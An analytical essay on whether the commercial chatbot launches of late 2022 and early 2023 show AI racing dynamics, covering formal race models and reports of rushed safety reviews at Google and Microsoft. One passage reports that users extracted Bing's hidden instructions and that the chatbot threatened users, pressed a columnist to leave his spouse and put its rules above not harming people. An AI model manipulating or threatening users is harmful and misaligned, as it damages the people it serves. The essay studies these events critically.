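# The commercial AI race set off by ChatGPT, 2022–2023, as evidence of racing dynamics

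## What racing dynamics are, and where the companies stood before ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Within ten weeks, Google had announced a rival, Bard, and Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Many writers on AI safety have taken those weeks as proof that competition makes AI developers cut their safety work. Whether they are right depends partly on what happened inside the companies and partly on how one defines a race, a question researchers had been working on since at least 2013.

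### Terms

Racing dynamics occur when developers speed up, or take less care, because they believe a rival may beat them. A race to the bottom is a narrower term for the outcome in which each developer lowers its safety standards to keep up with the others, though all would prefer higher ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI, treats a race to the bottom as a collective action problem. All the companies would do better if they cooperated, but each one, given what it expects of the others, does better by defecting. If they all cut safety work, each keeps roughly the same place in the ranking but has a more dangerous product.

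Much competition does not have this result. A price war is also a collective action problem for the firms in it, but it benefits their customers. Drug companies have strong reasons to reach the market early, yet Askell and colleagues note that they do not generally race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make failures expensive for the company that causes them. The argument also holds only if being first brings some real advantage. Late entrants can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and when these advantages outweigh the benefits of leading, a company has less reason to hurry.

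In this debate, "safety timelines" can mean two things. One is testing time, which a finished model or product spends in testing and in safety review (a company's internal checks for harm, bias and error) before release. The other is preparation time, the calendar time left to learn how to make very capable AI safe before anyone builds it. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that racing shortens both.

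Testing time and preparation time can shrink independently. A company might test a chatbot for a full year, then release it and impress its rivals so much that they double their research budgets, which would shorten preparation time but not testing time. A rushed launch of a weak product could do the reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the language model GPT-4, lists "a decline in safety standards" and accelerated AI timelines as separate consequences of racing. OpenAI uses the term "acceleration risk" for the overall danger that releasing a model speeds up rivals and lowers standards across the field.

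### A model of safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the best-known formal account of racing dynamics. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety slows it by one unit, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI turns out well; otherwise there is a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as disaster.

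Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader has an advantage of *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Its project would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*, which is also its expected value from overtaking. If the rival holds back, the leader wins, the leader's AI turns out well with probability *s*, and the rival's expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). The rival does better by overtaking when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. A leader who wants to stay ahead can therefore choose a safety level no higher than *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

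With enmity at 0.5, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can keep safety at 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.8 instead, the rival could win at a safety level of about 0.5. Winning would be worth 0.5 to the rival and letting the leader win only 0.4, so the rival would overtake. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader can keep safety at only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The rival loses in both cases, but having it close behind is enough to make the leader cut safety.

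Armstrong and colleagues model the equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, without modeling how teams reach it. They suggest that real teams might get there gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. Adding teams increases the danger in most versions of the model. The danger falls when skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because a team then gains little by skimping on safety.

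The 2013 model has one final winner, which makes it an awkward fit for chatbots. No company wins the chatbot market permanently, and one that launches second can launch again. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, and think their argument still applies if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and no company has an entrenched lead. The incentive to be first is weaker in such a race than in the 2013 model, but it is hard to say how much weaker.

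### What rivals know about each other

A surprising result in the 2013 paper is that disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams at maximal enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to gamble.

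The ranking of the last two cases depends on the values chosen, though. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 0.5, the same formulas give 50, 78 and 67 percent, which makes open information safer than private information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), a later model of states racing for a dangerous military technology, separates two effects of openness. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety sharply to win. In this model, openness on balance carries less risk than private knowledge, except where a small lead very probably decides the race.

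*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out a deeper limitation of the Armstrong model, which is that developers choose only once and so never watch a rival and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing themselves are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break a tacit truce.

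In theory, a public launch such as ChatGPT's could make competitors either more or less cautious. They learn how close the race is, which may frighten them into taking risks, but the launch also removes some of the secrecy that makes restraint hard to sustain.

### How much the prize explains

Companies might develop AI quickly without any race, because they are impatient for revenue or ignore the risks they impose on others. Gan (November 2026) tried to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for research on capabilities. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys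 the stakes of all three. One lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

The labs have two reasons to go faster than they would under a common rule that set the same research share for all of them. Each wants the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the main calibration, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance.

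Removing the contest for the prize, while each lab still ignores most of the danger it creates, lengthens the period to 55 months and cuts the risk to 12 percent. That recovers 37 of the 51 months and about 91 percent of the difference in risk. The share of that difference due to the contest depends heavily on which change comes first, however. If the labs first take full account of the danger from their own research, risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still running, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 69 percent if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average.

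These figures cannot show that a race actually took place. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the speed of the race and derived the strength of competition from it, choosing the strength that would make racing labs put half their computing power into research. The exercise does show that racing can be very dangerous even if nobody skips a test. The share of computing power for safety never changes in the main calibration, and the extra risk comes from moving on before safety knowledge has had time to grow. This loss of preparation time differs from the *s* in the 2013 model, which is closer to testing time, or to care in general.

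### What a real case would have to show

To fit these models, an episode must first involve a perceived threat. In the 2013 model, a team has no reason to cut safety if it does not mind losing or has a big enough lead. Evidence of a perceived threat has to come from what executives believed at the time. It is not enough that one launch followed another, since large products take months to build and the second company may have been about to launch anyway.

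To count as racing, the company must also respond by moving sooner than it otherwise would have. Showing this means comparing the actual date with an earlier plan, but companies seldom publish such plans.

Taking less care is separate from moving faster, and it is the change people most often assume. A company can gain speed by moving staff, spending more, or releasing something it had already finished checking. Showing that care, *s*, fell requires evidence that somebody shortened, skipped or overruled a review.

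Lastly, rivals have to respond to one company's cuts by making their own. A hurried launch that no rival responds to may be reckless, but it doesn't start a spiral.

A perceived threat and a faster response are enough for racing dynamics, and may be enough to leave the world with less time to prepare. A race to the bottom requires all four, as well as companies that would have preferred higher standards if their competitors had also kept to them.

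### The companies in autumn 2022

Google already had a working chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but tightly controlled public access to it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022), Google began letting small groups of users in the United States try its new models through an app on 25 August. Users had to request access. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*, whose title alludes to a Google engineer's claim earlier that year that LaMDA was sentient, describes guided demonstrations. In one, the user named a place to imagine; in another, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks; a third was a conversation about dogs. In October, Google (2022) began taking registrations in New Zealand, again with a gradual rollout.

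Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said it would license some of its technology to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market. Microsoft also ran Bing, which competed with Google's search engine, so it already had a product that could use what OpenAI built.

OpenAI was testing GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. According to OpenAI's system card, the company had been revising the model and its release plans since early that month, and had begun recruiting outside experts to probe for dangerous behavior. OpenAI had already warned about racing in its Charter, which Willison dates to April 2018. The Charter expressed concern that the late stages of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at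 most economically valuable work, would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

That promise did not cover the 2022 contest over chatbots, because nobody thought it had those odds of producing AGI within two years. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A company with that policy will tend to add to a race even while it worries about one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the clause about assisting others. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's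 chief executive, expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects but does not promise to stop competing.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, was the least visible of the four. It finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, citing the need for more internal safety testing, according to an encyclopedia entry that PrivacyTools mirrors. Holding back a finished product can serve as a costly signal, an action that shows intent credibly because the actor gives something up by taking it. But the signal works only if rivals know what the company is holding back, and in the autumn of 2022 people at OpenAI knew of Anthropic's chatbot only through rumor.

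## How one launch led to the next, November 2022 to March 2023

### OpenAI's two-week deadline

OpenAI had not planned to release a chatbot in 2022. Its staff had spent the year preparing GPT-4, and the company meant to release that model in early 2023 with a few chatbots for people to try it, according to Kevin Roose (2023), in the *New York Times* column *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, reports that officials at one point considered launching a chat-based assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface.

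The plan changed in mid-November. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had heard rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that Altman directed his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". In *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI, Karen Hao (2025) also traces the release to this rumor and adds that Anthropic had no imminent release planned. Roose counts thirteen days from the order to the launch on 30 November, which would date the order to about 17 November.

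The rumor was true but incomplete. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude (in early 2022, not the summer, according to Reuters) but was still holding it back. OpenAI's executives apparently expected Claude to appear sooner than it did. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that cannot see their rivals' capabilities still know the range they fall in, and so judge the odds correctly on average. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have hurried to beat a launch that was not imminent.

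All of these accounts depend on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. Reuters published its version three and a half years after the event, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to list their shares first, and that rivalry may have affected what people remembered. Roose's column is better evidence of what executives feared because it appeared within ten weeks of the launch. It says that some executives worried that rival companies would upstage them with their own chatbots before GPT-4 came out, but it does not name the rivals. The fear of a rival is therefore well supported, but the evidence that the rival was Anthropic is somewhat weaker.

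Roose also reports a second motive, which was to release a chatbot quickly with an older model and use the public's feedback to improve the new one. With GPT-4 due within months, this gave the executives some reason to hurry even without competitors, but hardly a reason to set a two-week deadline. ChatGPT came out about three and a half months ahead of the March plan.

OpenAI met the deadline by updating an unreleased chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of a model from 2020, and some employees expected the public to find it boring. They had also recently seen Meta's chatbot BlenderBot flop and Meta withdraw another language model, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI set up servers for 100,000 users.

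More than a million people had tried ChatGPT by 5 December, according to Carpenter (2022) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* Later that month, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tweeted that the service had reached two million users. Altman thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth and asked him to delete the tweet.

Estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers in early 2023 conflict. An outside estimate of 100 million circulated widely, but two people with knowledge of the numbers told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. In a note on Roose's column, Willison considered the lower figure much more reliable because the higher one came from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Even the lower figure was 300 times what OpenAI had prepared for. Google managers raised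 the alarm in December, when the public count was still one or two million, so the dispute matters little for understanding Google's reaction.

### Google's code red

In September 2022, an interviewer asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who his competitors were. He named Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok, but not OpenAI. The hosts of the podcast Hard Fork reminded him of this the following March, in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). Pichai answered that Google had followed OpenAI's earlier models and knew how good its researchers were, but that he was surprised by how much people liked ChatGPT. He suggested that Google's own staff had perhaps paid more attention to the ways such models go wrong.

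If Pichai's account is right, Google learned from ChatGPT that the public wanted a chatbot now, flaws included, and that people might start taking their questions to another company. It did not learn that a rival had overtaken it technically, because it already had LaMDA, which could do much the same things. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, what Google learned is closer to a rise in *e*, how much a team minds losing, than to news about any team's capability, *c*. A higher *e* lowers the level of safety a leader can keep, even if its lead has not changed.

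Google had a lot to lose from chatbots. More than 80 percent of its revenue in 2021 came from advertising, and a person who gets a complete answer in a few sentences has less reason to click on an advertisement. Nico Grant and Cade Metz (2022) described this problem in the *New York Times* on 21 December, and added that chatbots can produce false statements, bias and hate speech, which could harm Google's brand. Google therefore had a commercial reason to hold back a replacement for its search results, so its restraint before ChatGPT was probably not due only to concern for safety.

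Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. A memo and an audio recording obtained by the newspaper showed that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google had moved teams from its research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May.

A month later, the newspaper's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (2023) described the return of Google's founders. They had left their daily roles in 2019 and spent little time at the company since. In December, at Pichai's invitation, they held several meetings with executives, approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into the search engine. Google now planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot. It also shortened its safety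 review.

That list of products is weaker evidence of haste than it looks, because some of the work had clearly begun before ChatGPT. The list included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a tool for displaying shoes in three dimensions, and a third version of the test app that Google had opened to small groups in August. The slides that the newspaper reviewed also do not show which products Google had brought forward.

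Pichai himself denied the best-known detail. "I did not issue a code red," he told Hard Fork, laughing. He then conceded that other people at Google had probably sent emails saying there was one, and said he was asking teams to move with urgency. The denial contradicts the January report, which says that Pichai declared the code red, but not the December report, which attributes it to "management". Pichai confirmed the urgency, and the memo and recording had already shown that Google was reassigning staff, so little depends on who used the phrase. (OpenAI declared a code red of its own in December 2025, when, as Fortune (2025) put it, the roles had reversed and OpenAI was defending its position against Google.)

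The most specific order became public only in March 2025, when Wired published an account based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. According to Wired, Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, and she assembled a team of about 100 people from across the company. Quartz's report on the article quotes Hsiao as saying that Google wanted "quality over speed, but fast". At the time, Google said little in public. On 1 February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, citing CNBC, that an AI team had been told in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, but Google would not confirm that it planned a public chatbot.

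Google's 100-day deadline, set after a rival's launch, is strong evidence that it moved sooner than it otherwise would have. Before December, it had offered LaMDA only through guided demonstrations to small groups. It is impossible to say how much sooner Google moved, because no account of the period mentions a planned date for wider access, and Google may not have had one. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, had abandoned a plan with a rough date.

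### The week of 6 February

Pichai announced Bard on Monday 6 February, 68 days after the release of ChatGPT. He had told investors the week before that Google's latest AI would reach the public "very soon". *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that only a group of "trusted testers" got access to Bard, which ran on LaMDA, that day, and that everyone else would have to wait some weeks.

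Microsoft held its own event the next day at its headquarters in Redmond, where it presented a new version of Bing that answered questions in conversation and a browser with a similar assistant. Altman joined Nadella on stage. Only testers could use the new Bing at first, and Microsoft put everyone else on a waiting list. The press had reported in January that Microsoft was rebuilding Bing with a chatbot, and Google seems to have chosen the day before Microsoft's event deliberately, but no account from inside Google confirms this.

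That afternoon, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave an interview to Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge. In the interview, published as *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search* (2023), Nadella says that he first saw the new model in the summer of 2022, several months before ChatGPT, and decided then that it would change search. He tested it by asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then English. Nadella had an interest in presenting Microsoft as a pioneer, but his dates fit what OpenAI has published, since GPT-4 finished training that August and the model in Bing turned out to be GPT-4. ChatGPT's success may have affected when and how prominently Microsoft announced the new Bing, but it cannot have been the reason Microsoft started work on it.

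Microsoft's position was also almost the reverse of Google's. Google had about 93 percent of the search market and Bing slightly over 3 percent, according to figures that Bove (2023) quotes in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*. Nadella told Patel that every user Bing gained would add to Microsoft's profits, while Google had to defend all its users and margin. Microsoft therefore had a reason to move quickly even though it had little market share to lose.

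Patel observed that Microsoft and Google had been through a fairly calm period, and asked whether competing against Google's most important product would change that. Nadella first said that he admired Google and respected Pichai and his team. He said he had waited 20 years to bring real competition to search. He called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of the market and said he hoped Microsoft's innovation would make it want to come out and show that it could dance. He then made the remark people remember from the interview: "I want people to know that we made them dance".

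Nadella was taunting a much larger competitor in search. He was not talking about the pace of AI research in general, or about safety, which he discussed elsewhere in the interview when he described filters for harmful content and the value of keeping people involved in decisions. The remark is still unusual evidence, because companies in a race normally say that their rivals are forcing them to hurry, and Nadella said he wanted to make a rival respond. He was expressing a hope about what Google would do next, although the last sentence, quoted alone, sounds like a report of something Microsoft had already achieved. Google had declared its code red almost two months earlier, in response to ChatGPT.

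In Google's promotional material for Bard, the chatbot answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries by wrongly stating that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004. News of the error spread on Wednesday 8 February, and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by over $100 billion.

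Askell and colleagues think market pressure helps keep drug companies careful, but it is not clear that investors were reacting to carelessness when Google lost $100 billion over one wrong sentence about astronomy. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush whom Bove quotes, called the episode a "mini disaster" for public relations and said it had left investors worried about Google's AI work and its ability to defend its search business. If they sold because they thought Google was falling behind, the loss gave its executives a reason to catch up, and perhaps to check their advertisements for errors.

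### March

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. There is less evidence of a changed date for this launch than for any other in these months. Both accounts of OpenAI's earlier plans put GPT-4 in early 2023, and Reuters mentions March. The rumor about Anthropic had changed the release date of the chatbot, which used an older model, but apparently not that of the more powerful GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, so some of the public had already been using it for five weeks.

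Anthropic also opened Claude to customers on 14 March. It had held the chatbot back through the summer and autumn, and for another three and a half months after ChatGPT showed how large the demand was. The company that OpenAI had reportedly rushed to beat was therefore one of the last of the four to market. Rivals could have learned from its restraint only to the extent that they could see it.

On 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release, Google began giving the public access to Bard, first in the United States and Britain. One hundred days earlier was 11 December, close to when a council of senior Google executives met to review the company's AI products, less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. If Hsiao's team was given its 100 days around then, it seems to have come close to its deadline.

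The public's reaction to Bard was lukewarm, and Pichai acknowledged it. He told Hard Fork at the end of March that Google had deliberately used one of its smaller models, putting "a souped-up Civic" into a race with more powerful cars. He said a better model would follow soon, but he first wanted to be sure that Google could handle it. This can be read as an excuse for a weak product, but it also describes a way to respond quickly to a rival while limiting the risk, by releasing a less capable model than the company has. OpenAI had done something similar in November when it built ChatGPT on an older model and kept GPT-4 in testing.

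By late March all four companies had a chatbot that at least some outsiders could use. In early November only Google had offered anything similar, in a few guided demonstrations. The causes differ from one launch to the next. OpenAI brought ChatGPT's release forward because it feared a competitor, and ChatGPT's popularity led Google to launch Bard. Microsoft had begun work on Bing before either of those launches, and OpenAI released GPT-4 roughly when it had always planned to. The dates alone do not establish whether Anthropic released Claude in response to its rivals or because it had finished its safety work.

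### Pichai's reply and Nadella's retreat

Interviewers put Nadella's remark to Pichai several times that spring. He told Hard Fork that Nadella had said it partly so that people would ask Pichai about it, and that he found it ironic for a company of Microsoft's size to call anyone else an 800-pound gorilla. He also said that talk of a race and of being first sometimes concerned him, because the technology could do serious harm.

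Pichai went further in May, in Decoder's *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), an interview with Patel the day after Google announced AI features for nearly all its products. He said that Google had started work on its new AI search in 2022 and that what mattered was having a way to make search better, adding, "The rest is noise to me." When Patel asked why Google had reacted to OpenAI instead of moving first, Pichai said that Google had needed time to get the technology right. An error in a poem does no harm, he said, but a search engine must not invent a painkiller dose for a three-year-old. By June, his answer to Bloomberg about the dancing was "It's all part of the game," as quoted by Pastis (2023) in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*.

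Pichai had obvious reasons to play down Microsoft's influence, and his claim that work on AI search began in 2022 could mean before or after 30 November. The claim that Google was taking its time fits badly with a 100-day deadline, but better with the decision to keep the chatbot and the search engine separate at first, which kept Bard's mistakes out of the product Google's income depended on.

Nadella changed his own account of February too. In October 2023, testifying in the United States government's antitrust case against Google, he described his earlier optimism as "exuberance" at perhaps raising Microsoft's share of the search market from 3 percent to 3.5. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) notes that he had a strategic reason to sound modest. The government was arguing that Google's dominance left competitors little chance, and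 confidence from Nadella would have helped Google's defense. But Bing had also gained no market share from its chatbot by then, which was another reason for modesty.

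## What happened to safety review and testing time

Google and OpenAI both moved sooner because of a rival. Most of the evidence on whether companies also took less care in 2022 and 2023 comes from leaked documents and from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Many of these employees worked on teams that had been overruled, so they knew the process well but also had reason to be angry about it.

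### Google

The January 2023 *New York Times* article about the return of Google's founders also described a slide presentation on safety review. Google had set up a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check whether its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. The company would also find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology. "Recalibrate" could mean accepting more risk or less, but the faster approvals and self-review suggest that Google meant more.

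The main risks listed in the slides were legal ones, namely copyright, privacy and antitrust. Google was speeding up its reviews even though its own comparison had found that its tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content did worse in every category than OpenAI reported for its own.

A company presentation is good evidence of what managers intended, but it does not show that any particular product went through the Green Lane. Two weeks later, a Google spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Fortune that the company continued to test its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe". She was responding to a story about a possible rival to ChatGPT, not the Green Lane story, and her statement is compatible with a faster review.

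Bloomberg published a fuller report in April, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), Insurance Journal's reprint of that article, cites employees who say Google's leaders decided the public might forgive flaws in new products if the company called the products "experiments". Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles. She suggested that a score of 80 or 85 percent, instead of 99, might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Products would still need 100 percent in some categories, such as child safety.

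Her remark is the closest thing in the episode to a measured fall in *s*, the safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A senior manager named a lower threshold and gave the pace of releases as the reason. But Google kept its threshold for child safety, so standards fell only in some areas, which a single number cannot represent. Bloomberg also does not report Bard's score.

Google tested Bard on its own staff before opening it to the public, and by the company's count about 80,000 employees took part. One called the chatbot "a pathological liar". Another asked it how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would lead to a crash, and a third got answers about scuba diving that would probably have caused serious injury or death. In February, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. Google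 did a lot of testing for a product with a 100-day deadline, but what it did with the results is disputed.

According to Bloomberg's sources, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation submitted in March that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them. The *New York Times* reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) that two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Its sources were 15 current and former employees of the two companies and internal documents. The two reports probably describe the same objection and may share some sources. Wired reported in 2025 that such reviews used to take months, and that Google cut Bard's short and overruled objections.

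Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google told Wired that no team with a say in the launch had recommended against it. These accounts can all be true if the reviewers could only advise and Gennai forwarded their analysis without recommending against the launch. That is a guess, but if it is right, Google's statement is weak evidence of what the reviewers thought.

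Google's reviews before ChatGPT were also less strict than they might seem. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud products and customer deals, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, by February 2021. One former employee said that managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work". Google was careful mainly about who could use its most advanced models, and before the code red even its own engineers often had trouble getting access to them.

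After ChatGPT's release, Google told its safety and ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill the new AI tools, according to the employees cited in Insurance Journal. The responsible AI team also lost at least three members, including its head of governance, when Google's parent company laid off about 12,000 people in January. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others disagreed, and could cite a written evaluation that had not delayed the launch.

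### Microsoft

Evidence of haste at Microsoft predates ChatGPT. The company had an ethics and society team that helped product designers apply its AI principles. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, from March 2023, reports that the team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Platformer obtained audio of a later meeting in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change by saying that the pressure from Nadella and from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very high" to move OpenAI's latest models into customers' hands "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was evolving and would not disappear.

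Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team on 6 March 2023, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees and reached far beyond AI ethics. Most of the team had already gone in October. These facts weaken the case that Microsoft was getting rid of its critics in the middle of a race, though the timing, a month after the new Bing launched, made it look as if it was. Microsoft also kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules for AI, and said that it had increased the number of people doing such work over the previous six years. Former members of the team replied that somebody had to turn those rules into product decisions, which had been their job.

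The October recording is more revealing than the March layoffs, because in it an executive gives speed as the reason for breaking up a team that looked for harms. ChatGPT can't have been the cause, since OpenAI had not released it yet. Microsoft was pursuing search revenue, and later told investors that each percentage point of the market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Employees told Platformer that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as the company focused on shipping AI tools faster than its rivals. Competition therefore probably did play a part, but it had begun before ChatGPT's release.

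A similar dispute to the one over Bard had already arisen over an earlier product. In 2022, Microsoft's ethics team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. In tests, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The researchers suggested blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several countries in October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before the launch in response to the memo.

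The April *Times* report also describes even earlier warnings. In documents from about May 2022, Microsoft ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. In a March 2023 email quoted in the report, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things that could be fixed later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks.

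Schillace's email stated the belief behind racing dynamics more plainly than most executives have. If a few weeks can decide a market permanently, almost any review takes too long. But he wrote the email after Microsoft had launched the new Bing, so it cannot explain that launch. The quoted words also do not make clear whether the things that could wait included safety. Microsoft and Google both told the newspaper that they had limited the first release of their chatbots and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content.

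Those filters did not prevent Bing's best-known failure. Within days of the launch on 7 February, users had got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and its internal code name, Sydney. In long conversations, it produced threats and declarations of love. It told Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist, that he did not love his spouse and should be with the chatbot instead. It told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its instructions, that "my rules are more important than not harming you". Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made the chatbot end any conversation in which a user asked about its feelings. The company said that long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and later raised the limit in steps to 30 turns.

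This problem had already appeared during testing, so a few more weeks of testing would not necessarily have prevented it. Microsoft had been testing chatbots under the name Sydney since late 2020, at first in India. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out and almost eleven weeks before the new Bing did, a user of a test version complained on Microsoft's support forum. The user posted an exchange in which the chatbot called the complaint futile and said, "You are alone and powerless." A single forum post is easy to miss, and Microsoft either did not notice the problem or did not fix it.

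Sydney is therefore good evidence that Microsoft's checks were inadequate, but not that ChatGPT shortened them. The quick fix also somewhat supports Schillace's argument, at least for a chatbot whose worst behavior upset people without injuring them. The argument would be much harder to defend for a system that could do irreversible harm before anyone limited it.

### OpenAI

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch on Twitter. She had firsthand knowledge, but she was also explaining why she had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause Altman's removal.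 His reply disputes what Toner's account implies about the firing, but not what she said about the launch.

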